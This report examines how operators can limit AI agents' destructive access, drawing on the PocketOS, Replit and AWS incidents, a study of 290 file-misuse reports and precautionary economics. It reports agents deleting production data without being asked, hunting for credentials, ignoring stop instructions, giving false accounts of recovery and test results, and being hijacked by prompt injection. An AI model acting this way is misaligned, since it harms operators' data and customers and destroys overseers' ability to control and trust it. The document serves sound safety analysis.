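# Precautionary limits on AI agents' access to destructive capabilities

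## What does it mean to give an AI agent destructive access?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, often with no person approving each step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its agents as working in a loop in which they plan, act, observe the result, adjust, and repeat until they finish the task or need a person. Companies now use agents to write and run code, change databases and manage the rented computers that run their services. The same abilities let an agent delete those databases and shut those computers down, and some agents have deleted live data that nobody had asked them to touch.

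An AI agent has destructive access when it could delete, overwrite, disclose or disable something of value. The operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent, decides how much of this access to allow, sometimes deliberately but often by leaving a default in place. Security agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and engineers disagree about how far operators should restrict it.

### From a request to a live system

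Suppose a developer at a small company tells a coding agent to "fix the failing deployment." A deployment installs a new version of software on the computers that run it, and this one has stopped with an error.

The developer's request goes first to the harness, the program that runs the actions an agent requests. In Anthropic's coding product, for example, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The harness passes the request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model only produces text, so it writes a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as reading the deployment log. The harness checks the call against the operator's rules (always allow, ask a person first, or block), runs it if the rules permit, and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next call.

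Suppose the log shows that the new version cannot log in to its database because the passwords do not match. The model could look for the right password or ask the developer. It could also clear the error by deleting the storage volume that holds the database and creating an empty one with a password that works. To do anything on the cloud provider's systems, the agent needs a credential, which is a key or token that proves its holder may do certain things. The agent sends this credential with its command, and the provider's server checks that it is valid and covers the action, then carries out the command. If the deleted volume belongs to production (the live systems and data that customers or staff depend on, as opposed to a test environment), the company loses its working database.

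In that last step, the server receives a token and a command, but not the instruction "fix the failing deployment". In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of a customer of the cloud provider Railway. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway after the incident, Abdelwahab reports that the company's interface ran the deletion because the token was valid, exactly as it would have for an ordinary deployment script.

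This is why an agent's credential, not its instructions, determines what it can do. A model follows instructions only with some probability. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a model never to do something also gives only a statistical guarantee, which varies with the input and the context. If a model correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the other 1%. The server checks a token outside the model, so the result does not depend on how anyone phrased the task. A written rule such as "never delete data without asking" is also only an instruction. Crane had rules of that kind in place at PocketOS, the company that owned the deleted database, and afterwards called them "advisory, not enforcing" in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

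*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote with five other cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a related hypothetical case. An organisation gives an agent write access across its file systems so that it can install security patches. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions cover both, regardless of what the employee is permitted to do.

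The harness can limit what an agent does by blocking a tool call before it reaches any server. But it has to detect that the call is dangerous, and an agent that is allowed to run any command on a computer can write a deletion in many ways. The operator also has to count every credential the agent can access, including those nobody meant to give it. At PocketOS, the agent found the token it used in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete production data.

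Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage that one failure can do, given what the agent can reach. Abdelwahab's list of Railway's tokens shows how much this can vary for the same agent on the same task. An account token gives access to every workspace its owner belongs to, a workspace token gives access to one workspace, and a project token can be limited to one environment within a project. An agent that can reach only a project token for the test environment may still delete a database while fixing the deployment, but it can delete only the test database.

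### Destructive, irreversible and in production

People often call an action "destructive" when they mean that it is permanent, or that it hits a live system. These are separate properties. A destructive action deletes, overwrites, discloses or disables something of value. An irreversible action has effects that nobody can undo at acceptable cost. An action is in production when it touches the live systems. Any of the three can occur without the others:

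| Action | Destructive | Irreversible | In production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a test database that a script can rebuild in a minute | Yes | No | No |
| Send real customers a blank email from a test server | No | Yes | No |
| Add an empty table to the live database | No | No | Yes |
| Pay a supplier's invoice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the only copy of some results from a test machine | Yes | Yes | No |
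| Delete a live volume that the provider keeps for 48 hours | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delete a live volume that has no other copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An operator who guards only against deletion leaves other irreversible actions, such as payments, unguarded. Singapore's governance framework for agents calls for human approval especially before irreversible actions such as payments, according to Fintech News Singapore. Guarding only production systems also leaves results stored on a test machine unprotected.

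The two live volumes come from Railway's own history. Deletions made from its dashboard used to take effect after 48 hours, while the same deletions made through the API, the interface that scripts and agents use, took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would now wait 48 hours too. The command was as destructive as before, but it could now be undone during the wait. So whether a command can be reversed depends heavily on the system that receives it, and an operator cannot tell from the command alone. Reversibility can be hard to judge even afterwards. Crane's company resorted to a three-month-old backup before Railway recovered the data.

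The labels in common use for agents' tools do not cover all of this. The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's author mark whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive or merely additive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. It has no label for irreversible changes or for production systems. The defaults are cautious, so a tool without labels counts as potentially destructive. But a harness that asks for confirmation whenever a tool is labelled destructive would interrupt the developer over a throwaway test database, and could let a payment through if the tool's author had honestly marked it as additive. The standard's maintainers also stress that the labels are hints, and a tool falsely labelled read-only can still delete files.

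The six agencies' guidance comes closer to what an operator needs because it recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards accordingly.

### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

The developer with the failing deployment does not know how likely the agent is to delete the volume, because nobody has run this model on this company's systems often enough to find out. Environmental policy has dealt with such decisions for decades using the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protection against serious or irreversible harm before anyone has proven that the harm will occur. In *Precautions & nature*, Cass Sunstein counts at least twenty definitions of the principle and places them on a continuum from weak to strong.

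The usual example of the weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The measures still have to be worth their cost, and the damage has to be grave enough to warrant them.

For the strong form of the precautionary principle, writers usually cite a 1998 statement by 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published it in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Its central passage calls for precaution against threats of harm, without requiring that the harm be serious or the measures cost-effective, and says that whoever proposes the activity "should bear the burden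 of proof". It also calls for decision-makers to examine all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

Under the weak form, the operator keeps the agent but changes the setup around it. The operator can't quantify the risk, but that doesn't justify leaving an account-wide token on the developer's laptop when creating a narrower one takes ten minutes, or keeping only one copy of the database when storage is cheap. The operator can skip a measure that would take a month of engineering to protect data worth a day's work.

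The strong form reverses the default, so the agent may not delete production volumes until whoever wants it to have that right has shown that this is safe. In the meantime, the agent can diagnose the fault and propose a deletion, and a person carries it out. "Doing nothing" is a mild restriction here, since it is how the company worked before it had the agent. Deciding who has to convince whom is harder. At Wingspread, the proponent was typically a company and the other party was the public. In a small firm, the developer who wants the access, the manager who grants it and the owner of the data may be one person, while the customers who would be harmed by the loss have no say. To take the strong form seriously, the operator has to make somebody responsible for refusing access that hasn't been shown to be safe.

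Sunstein accepts the weak form and calls the strongest forms incoherent, because precautions bring risks of their own. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and notes that a ban is only one of the available measures. An operator can apply the strong form to deletion, for example, while letting the agent read logs freely. An operator's question is also much narrower than the one people usually apply the principle to in debates about AI. Ethics Unwrapped, a programme at the University of Texas, asked whether the principle could settle the morality of developing AI at all and answered "probably not", since experts disagree so widely about the facts. An operator, by contrast, can list what a token gives access to, estimate the losses from a day without the database, and test the agent on a copy first.

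Least privilege is an older computer security rule that puts precaution into practice. It gives a program or person only the access a task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. The rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software because, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, nobody knows what the task is until the user types it.

Defence in depth means using several safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. For an agent, these might be training that makes the model cautious about deletions, an access token that does not permit them, and a person who has to approve them.

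### Who decides, and what they disagree about

The operator chooses the credential, tools and environment from what others have built. The model and the harness's defaults may come from different companies. PocketOS, for example, was running Anthropic's model inside a coding tool from Cursor. The infrastructure provider decides which kinds of token exist and whether a deletion takes effect immediately. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right scope obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

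With responsibility spread this widely, each party can blame another. After a failure, according to the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), the model's provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the team that built the application blames the model's limits. Industry bodies have tried to assign responsibility in advance. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) builds on a framework that divides 247 control objectives among five roles, from cloud provider to customer. Such lists are useful for contracts and audits, but they relieve the operator of little responsibility, because the operator is usually the only party who knows what the data is worth and whether another copy exists.

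Opinion on what operators should do ranges from withholding access to trusting agents with more of it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, though the same guidance describes widening an agent's access in phases as evaluations come in. Crane would limit tokens by operation, environment and resource, and require confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself. Abdelwahab emphasises reversibility, so that every destructive action can be undone whoever sends the command. Others would trust agents more. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents tend to treat confirmation prompts as friction and rely instead on sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues that harnesses are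 built on assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these become outdated as models improve. That reasoning favours dropping a restriction on permissions once models have stopped making the mistake it was meant to catch.

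## What has gone wrong when agents had such access?

The PocketOS deletion is the best documented failure of this kind, because the company that lost the data and the company that hosted it both published accounts within days. Other cases are less clear, and at least one widely reported deletion seems to have involved no agent.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. The deletion happened on 24 April 2026, though some sources say 25 April. Crane, the company's founder, posted his account on 25 April, wrote that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, and called 23 April "the day before our incident".

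The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cursor. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before releasing them to customers, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found a token that Crane had created for managing web domains. It then sent Railway's API a single request to delete the volume, which Railway's server carried out without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

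The volume held the production database. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This is weaker evidence than Crane's word for it, "confession", suggests, because a model asked to explain an action writes a plausible account from the conversation so far and may have no reliable access to what produced the action. The explanation is most useful on points that a log of tool calls could confirm, such as whether the agent ran any check before deleting.

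The backups disappeared along with the data. Crane blames the design, since Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume and its documentation said that wiping the volume would delete them. Abdelwahab instead says that the agent's request went to an older part of the API, which passed the deletion on to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also had disaster backups at another site, but PocketOS did not know about them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

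Those hours included a Saturday morning, when people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The backup he had restored was three months old, so firms that had signed up after it was made no longer had accounts, although the payment system was still billing them.

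That Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News his team restored the backups 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. By then, about two days had passed since the deletion. The data had been recoverable all along, but through a backup that PocketOS had not arranged and could not see, and operators cannot plan on having one.

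Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed and that this one had been created with the widest scope available. Both can be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where the holder can act but not which operations they can perform. A token for managing a live service's domains probably needs access to production, so limiting it to that environment might still have allowed it to delete the production volume.

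PocketOS had taken the precautions that vendors usually recommend. It was paying for what Crane considered the best model on sale, had written safety rules for the project, and was running the agent in staging. None of these precautions limited what the token could do. Crane told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day, but that he had thought his company was protected.

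### Replit, Amazon and a Swedish television season

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose platform lets people build software by describing it. According to Fortune, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the live system. The freeze was an instruction to the agent and did not change its access to the database.

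The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database to an earlier state. He tried anyway and recovered the data. Had he believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable records. He later told Fortune that he had learned to challenge such statements.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases would probably have saved Lemkin's data. It would not have been enough at PocketOS, which already had a separate staging environment, because the agent there found a credential that was valid outside it.

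Even a mode meant to stop an agent from acting can fail. Crane recounts a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands, deleting files and stopping programs. A member of Cursor's team publicly attributed this to a critical bug in the product's planning mode.

The cause of an outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that a system used by customers had been down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer using it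 and gave it the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said any developer tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. The newspaper had also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

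The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon acknowledged that AI tools were involved but called this a coincidence. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. If the newspaper's sources are right, the agent used those permissions for a deletion it had chosen itself, so the outage required both the permissions and the agent's choice. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but its reply leaves open whether an engineer would have chosen to delete the environment. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which is sensible on either account.

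The dispute resumed in March 2026 after further outages at Amazon. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, the reference was removed from the document before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was an engineering team's error, which the company's systems had allowed to spread further than it should have.

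On 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to a server and that the agent had deleted a whole season of the reality series *The Challenge*. The season was fully edited and due to premiere on TV4 a month later. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, relayed the claim that many hundreds of days of work were permanently lost, along with TV4's reply that there had been a technical breakdown and that it knew nothing about AI being involved. The same day, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the AI claim as disputed.

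TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion, that no AI was involved, and that a backup had failed, as Priestley (2026) reported on 19 October in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The raw footage survived, but the series has to be recut and the premiere has moved to 2027. TV4 was investigating its own programme, but the only evidence that AI was involved comes from Aftonbladet's anonymous sources. Based on the public evidence, this should not count as an agent incident. It does show how easily people outside a company can mistake an ordinary human error for an agent's.

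### What 290 public reports contain

A handful of famous cases cannot show which kinds of failure are common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) was the first systematic attempt to find out. It covers 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub, where users can file complaints about a program. The others came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (11). The study excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

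They then sorted the 290 reports by how much each one established. In 158, someone had suffered confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a flaw without showing that it had caused damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, checked its labels against their own, and reviewed the rest of its output. The finer categories therefore depend more on judgement than the totals do.

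The study covers agents that run on a user's own machine and the files they can reach there. It does not cover access to databases or cloud services, so it complements the PocketOS and Amazon cases but does not show how typical they are.

Zhong and colleagues measured harm in the 207 reports that described either a confirmed incident or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting was the most common kind, at 44%. Agents replaced source code with placeholders, emptied files or swapped real data for invented data. Deletion accounted for 39%, so an operator who considers only deletion would miss more than half of the harm. Leaked secrets, such as passwords and keys, accounted for 17%.

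In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, into system files, personal files or secrets. One agent installing a tool corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, losing all the saved configurations and tokens. Another tried to repair one missing file and removed all the programs used to build the software.

Where the researchers could tell whether the user got the data back, some or all of it was permanently lost in 40% of cases. The loss was total in 23% of cases, such as personal files with no backup, and partial in 17%, such as recent work not yet saved to version control. Recovery was easy in another 31% and took substantial effort in 29%.

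The 40% figure probably overstates how often a destructive mistake is permanent, because someone who restores a file in a minute has little reason to post about it. Leaks bias the figure in the opposite direction, because a stolen key can't be made secret again and the victim may not know there is anything to report. In 8% of the reports where the study could judge awareness, the affected user never learned of the harm. Security researchers had reported those cases, most of which involved silent theft of credentials.

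Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the reports where the study could judge this, but the agents seldom told them. Where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of reports, acknowledged the damage in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, such as fake test results or invented recovery steps. Lemkin's experience with the rollback fits this pattern. Operators need a way to detect damage that doesn't depend on the agent reporting it.

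For causes, the researchers went back to all 290 reports and asked whether the model, the harness or the user had contributed.

| Contributor | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | The action did not match what the user meant (130); the model did not follow an instruction (56); prompt injection (21) |
| Harness | 218 | A guardrail did not prevent the misuse (147); a fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task (130) |
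| User | 105 | The user had switched to approving everything automatically (80); the approval request did not show what the command would do (31) |

The three totals add up to 491, so at least 101 reports, over a third of the collection, must have involved more than one of the causes. The number would be that low only if each of those reports involved all three.

Sometimes the model badly misread its instructions, as when an agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. In other cases it was asked to delete files but deleted too many. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. Other errors were purely technical, as when an agent tried to delete a file named `~`, a character that also stands for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory.

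In 28 reports, the model had lost an instruction. When a session grows long, the harness condenses the earlier conversation to make room and can omit a rule the user gave at the start. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone cannot fix this, because the model no longer receives the rule.

Harness failures outnumber model failures in this collection, but that does not show that harnesses are the bigger danger. The reports come mainly from GitHub, where people complain about products, and the product here is the harness, so many of the complaints will be about harnesses. The 83 reports of flaws without demonstrated damage probably also add to the count of harness failures.

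Failures can have overlapping causes, and seeing how they overlap is more useful to an operator than ranking them. In one case, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The model deleted the files, but the harness's protection was too rigid for an ordinary task, and the user had turned it off. Changing any one of these three things might have saved the files. Zhong and colleagues drew a similar conclusion and built an experimental filesystem, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

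### From counts to a rate

Operators deciding whether to give an agent access cannot tell from public reports how often agents cause this kind of damage. People write about the session in which an agent wiped a drive, but not about the thousands in which it did its work.

The rate of harm is highly uncertain because the study gives no basis for estimating what share of harms became public. Suppose, for illustration, that coding agents ran 100 million sessions during the study period. If every harm became public, the 158 confirmed incidents would amount to fewer than two per million sessions. If only one harm in a thousand became public, the rate would be between one and two per thousand sessions.

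The collection can't support comparisons between products, for the same reason. It has 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about GitHub's Copilot, but the difference may reflect how many people use each product, how much freedom they give it and where they report problems.

The counts of incidents contain errors too. A database that had relied on the first reports from Sweden would list an AI incident that TV4 found was caused by a human. Summaries can also leave out later developments. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, includes *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* in its incident monitor. The entry's AI-generated text reports "significant data loss" and does not mention that Railway recovered the data.

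Even a good estimate of how often agents do harm would need a unit, such as per action or per session, because a rate that seems negligible per action may be intolerable for a heavy user. Zhong and colleagues note that one session can run to hundreds of steps. If each action has an independent chance *p* of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in a session of *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in 100,000 and 300 actions, that is about 0.3% per session. A team running 100 such sessions a day would then expect a harmful action about every three days.

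The companies that build and run agents are better placed to measure how often this happens, since they can also count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes testing a classifier that blocks dangerous actions on 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work and 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. These counts can't be used to calculate a rate, because Anthropic picked the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, and it does not say how many sessions it drew on.

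These sources also do not show whether agents make such mistakes more often than the people who would otherwise do the work. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but nobody outside the company can check this without counts of the work done with and without those tools.

### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic also keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved, and it distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The distinction matters to operators because a precaution that works against one may not work against another.

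The first is overreach, which Anthropic calls "overeager behavior". The agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but does more than the user would approve of. Anthropic attributes several past incidents to this behavior. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run database migrations, which change how a database is organised, on a production system.

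Other examples adapted from the log also began with ordinary tasks. When a user said "cancel my job", the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to somebody else. Another agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching for other tokens without asking. PocketOS's agent did much the same before it deleted the volume. Anthropic notes that such behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

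In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. It mistakes a shared resource for a test resource, or somebody else's branch for its own. The PocketOS case seems to combine overreach with an honest mistake. The agent overreached by looking for a token and deleting a volume that nobody had mentioned. If its explanation is accurate, it also mistakenly believed that the volume belonged only to staging. Had that been true, PocketOS would have lost only some test data.

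In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result that the agent reads. Zhong and colleagues found this in only 21 of their 290 reports, but the consequences included leaked secrets and lasting access to the user's machine. The low count is a poor guide to future risk, because accidents happen wherever an agent is working, while an attacker can look for the agent with the most valuable access and keep trying.

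The last reason is a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, although it tests every model for it before release. That statement comes from the company that makes the models and dates from the Claude 4.6 generation, so it may not hold for later models or other companies' models. The false accounts in the 290 reports do not refute it, because an agent that invents test results misleads its user, but this does not by itself show that the agent has a separate goal.

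An outsider often can't tell which of the four was the cause, because a deleted database looks the same in every case and the agent's own explanation may be wrong. Clearer instructions may reduce overreach, and clearer labels on test and production systems may prevent some honest mistakes. An operator can't count on either to stop an attacker or a model with its own aims, whereas a limit on what the token permits works in all four cases.

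## Why treat an irreversible loss differently from an expensive one?

Limiting what a token permits protects against every cause of a dangerous action, but it also stops the agent from doing some useful work. The simplest way to weigh the two is by expected value, where the operator grants access if the benefit exceeds the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose the right to delete production volumes is worth $10,000 a quarter and brings a 1% chance per quarter of losing $500,000. The expected loss is $5,000, so by this rule the operator should grant the right.

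This rule gives irreversible losses no special treatment. Permanently losing data, at a cost to the company of 500, counts the same as losing data that costs 500 to restore. This view has some merit. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time is linear. PocketOS recovered its data, but its customers could not recover the Saturday they lost. Anyone who wants a separate rule for irreversible losses has to explain what expected value leaves out.

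### What an operator can learn by waiting

One answer comes from two 1974 papers, one by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) restates the argument using a tract of land that a planner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. The planner doesn't yet know how valuable the land will be in either state, but will find out at the start of the second period. Because development is permanent, the planner can use that information to choose between the two only if the land was preserved in the first period.

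Let A be the land's second-period value if preserved and B its value if developed. A planner who waits will pick whichever turns out to be larger, so waiting is worth E[max(A, B)] in the second period, where E is the expected value. A planner who ignores the chance to learn compares only the averages and gets max(E[A], E[B]). The first amount is never smaller than the second, and economists call the difference option value. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used the averages.

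Option value does not depend on risk aversion, but the OECD describes learning as a necessary condition for it, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Waiting therefore has no benefit for an operator who will know no more next quarter than today.

An operator can withdraw an agent's permission in a minute, so granting one differs somewhat from building on land, but the operator may be unable to reverse the damage the agent does before then. Suppose that delete rights add 10 a quarter to the value of what the agent can do without them, and that the operator is planning for two quarters. The agent is sound with probability 0.9. A faulty agent still does useful work in its first quarter with the rights, but it also causes a loss of x, and the operator then withdraws the rights.

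If the operator grants the rights now, a sound agent brings in 20 and a faulty one brings in 10 − x. The expected value is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − x), or 19 − 0.1x. The operator can instead run a trial quarter without delete rights and give up that quarter's 10. If the trial reveals whether the agent is faulty, the operator grants the rights only to a sound one, and the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

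| Loss from a faulty agent (x) | Grant now | Trial that reveals the fault | Trial that reveals nothing | Never grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 100 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 190 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | −31 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The trial is the best choice once x exceeds 100, although granting access now is better than never granting it until x reaches 190. An operator who compares only those last two options will therefore choose wrongly when x is between 100 and 190. At 150, for example, granting now is worth 4, but the trial is worth 9. If the probability of a fault is *q*, granting now is worth 10 − *q*x more than the trial, so the trial is better whenever the expected loss from a fault exceeds the quarter's benefit that the trial gives up.

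The example adds no penalty for permanence itself. The calculation is the same whether x is 150 because the data is gone for good or because rebuilding it costs 150. The result depends on how cheaply the company can repair the damage. If it can restore the same data from a separate backup for 30, granting access now is worth 16 and the trial only 9, so granting access now becomes the better choice.

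That assumes the backup works, and TV4's did not. Suppose an attempt to restore the data costs 30 and a failed attempt leaves the company with a loss of 1,000. Granting access now is then better than the trial only if fewer than 7% of attempts fail. The decision therefore depends as much on the quality of the recovery system as on that of the agent.

The trial also has to reveal something about how the agent handles deletion, which is hard when the agent cannot delete anything. A quarter of good work might show that the agent writes sound code without showing what it would do with a volume it mistook for a test copy. If the trial reveals nothing, the operator faces the same odds afterwards and has lost a quarter's benefit. Even a partly informative trial may not be worth running. When x is 150, a trial that catches half of all faulty agents is worth 2, while granting access now is worth 4.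 The trial would have to catch nearly two thirds of faulty agents to match that. To learn more, the operator could let the agent request deletions that nobody carries out, or give it full rights over a copy of the database. Either test would have to run long enough for a rare fault to have a chance to appear.

Precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that policy costs may be impossible to recover, as with equipment that has only one use. Similarly, a month of work on a custom approval system is wasted if the next model makes the system pointless. Option value is therefore an argument for restrictions that are easy to impose and remove, such as a token without delete rights.

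Economists' result that uncertainty favours holding back is firmest for all-or-nothing choices like this one. It does not always hold for choices of degree, such as how many databases to open to an agent. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails under some preferences about spreading benefits over time.

### Small risks taken a thousand times a day

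In the worked example, the agent is either sound or faulty. But even a good agent may make a rare error, and it has many opportunities to do so. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) studies what insurers call ruin problems, where one possible outcome is an unrecoverable loss. The standard case is a gambler who loses his whole fortune and can't return to the game. A small risk of ruin can look reasonable each time someone takes it, but with enough repetitions ruin becomes almost certain.

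Suppose an agent makes one unrecoverable error per 100,000 actions and takes 1,000 actions a day. The chance of at least one such error is about 1% on the first day, passes 50% after ten weeks, and reaches about 97% after a year, or 365,000 actions (1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰). To keep the yearly chance below 1%, the agent could make such an error at most about once in 36 million actions.

Repetition makes recoverable losses easier to accept because they average out. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, compares a coin flip for ten dollars with a sure four dollars. People may reasonably disagree about a single flip, but a long series will almost certainly average close to five dollars a flip, so nearly everyone should prefer the series to four dollars each time. Similarly, if each of the agent's errors costs 30 to repair, the company can expect three or four a year and budget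 about 110 for them. If the first error closes the company, it can't spread the loss over later years. At this error rate, the company would last 100 days on average, and it would lose all its later profits along with the data.

The 97% figure assumes that every action carries the same independent risk, which may be wrong. Suppose instead that one agent in ten makes an unrecoverable error every 10,000 actions on average and the other nine never do. The average across agents is still one per 100,000, but the chance of a loss within a year is only about 10%, because the operator has a one in ten chance of having a faulty agent. A trial that exposes the fault is then very useful, since a faulty agent would make its first error after only ten days on average. If all agents carry the same small risk, a clean trial is much weaker evidence about the coming year.

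The calculation also includes only actions that could destroy something. If the operator limits the agent's access so that only ten of its thousand daily actions can touch production data, and the same error rate applies to those ten, the yearly chance drops from 97% to under 4% without any improvement to the model.

### When is losing a database ruin?

Taleb and colleagues reserve their precautionary principle for harm that spreads through a whole system and ends in total, irreversible ruin, such as human extinction, so they would not apply it to the loss of a company's database. For local harm they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and they regard an individual's decision to "bet the farm" as generally a matter of personal preference.

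They also argue that ruin has an effectively infinite cost, so no finite benefit can justify even a tiny chance of it. This argument does not hold for a business, because a company is worth a finite amount and its owners may sensibly risk it, as founders do when they put their savings into one. The arithmetic of repeated exposure still applies, because a bankrupt company cannot make up its losses next year.

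Losing a database ruins an operator that can't continue without the data, can't rebuild it from other records, and can't survive long enough to try. PocketOS came closer to this than most, although Crane could still rebuild bookings from other records. TV4 can recut its season from the raw footage, which is expensive but won't ruin the channel. A credential that reaches everything a large company owns is more likely to ruin it than the loss of any one database.

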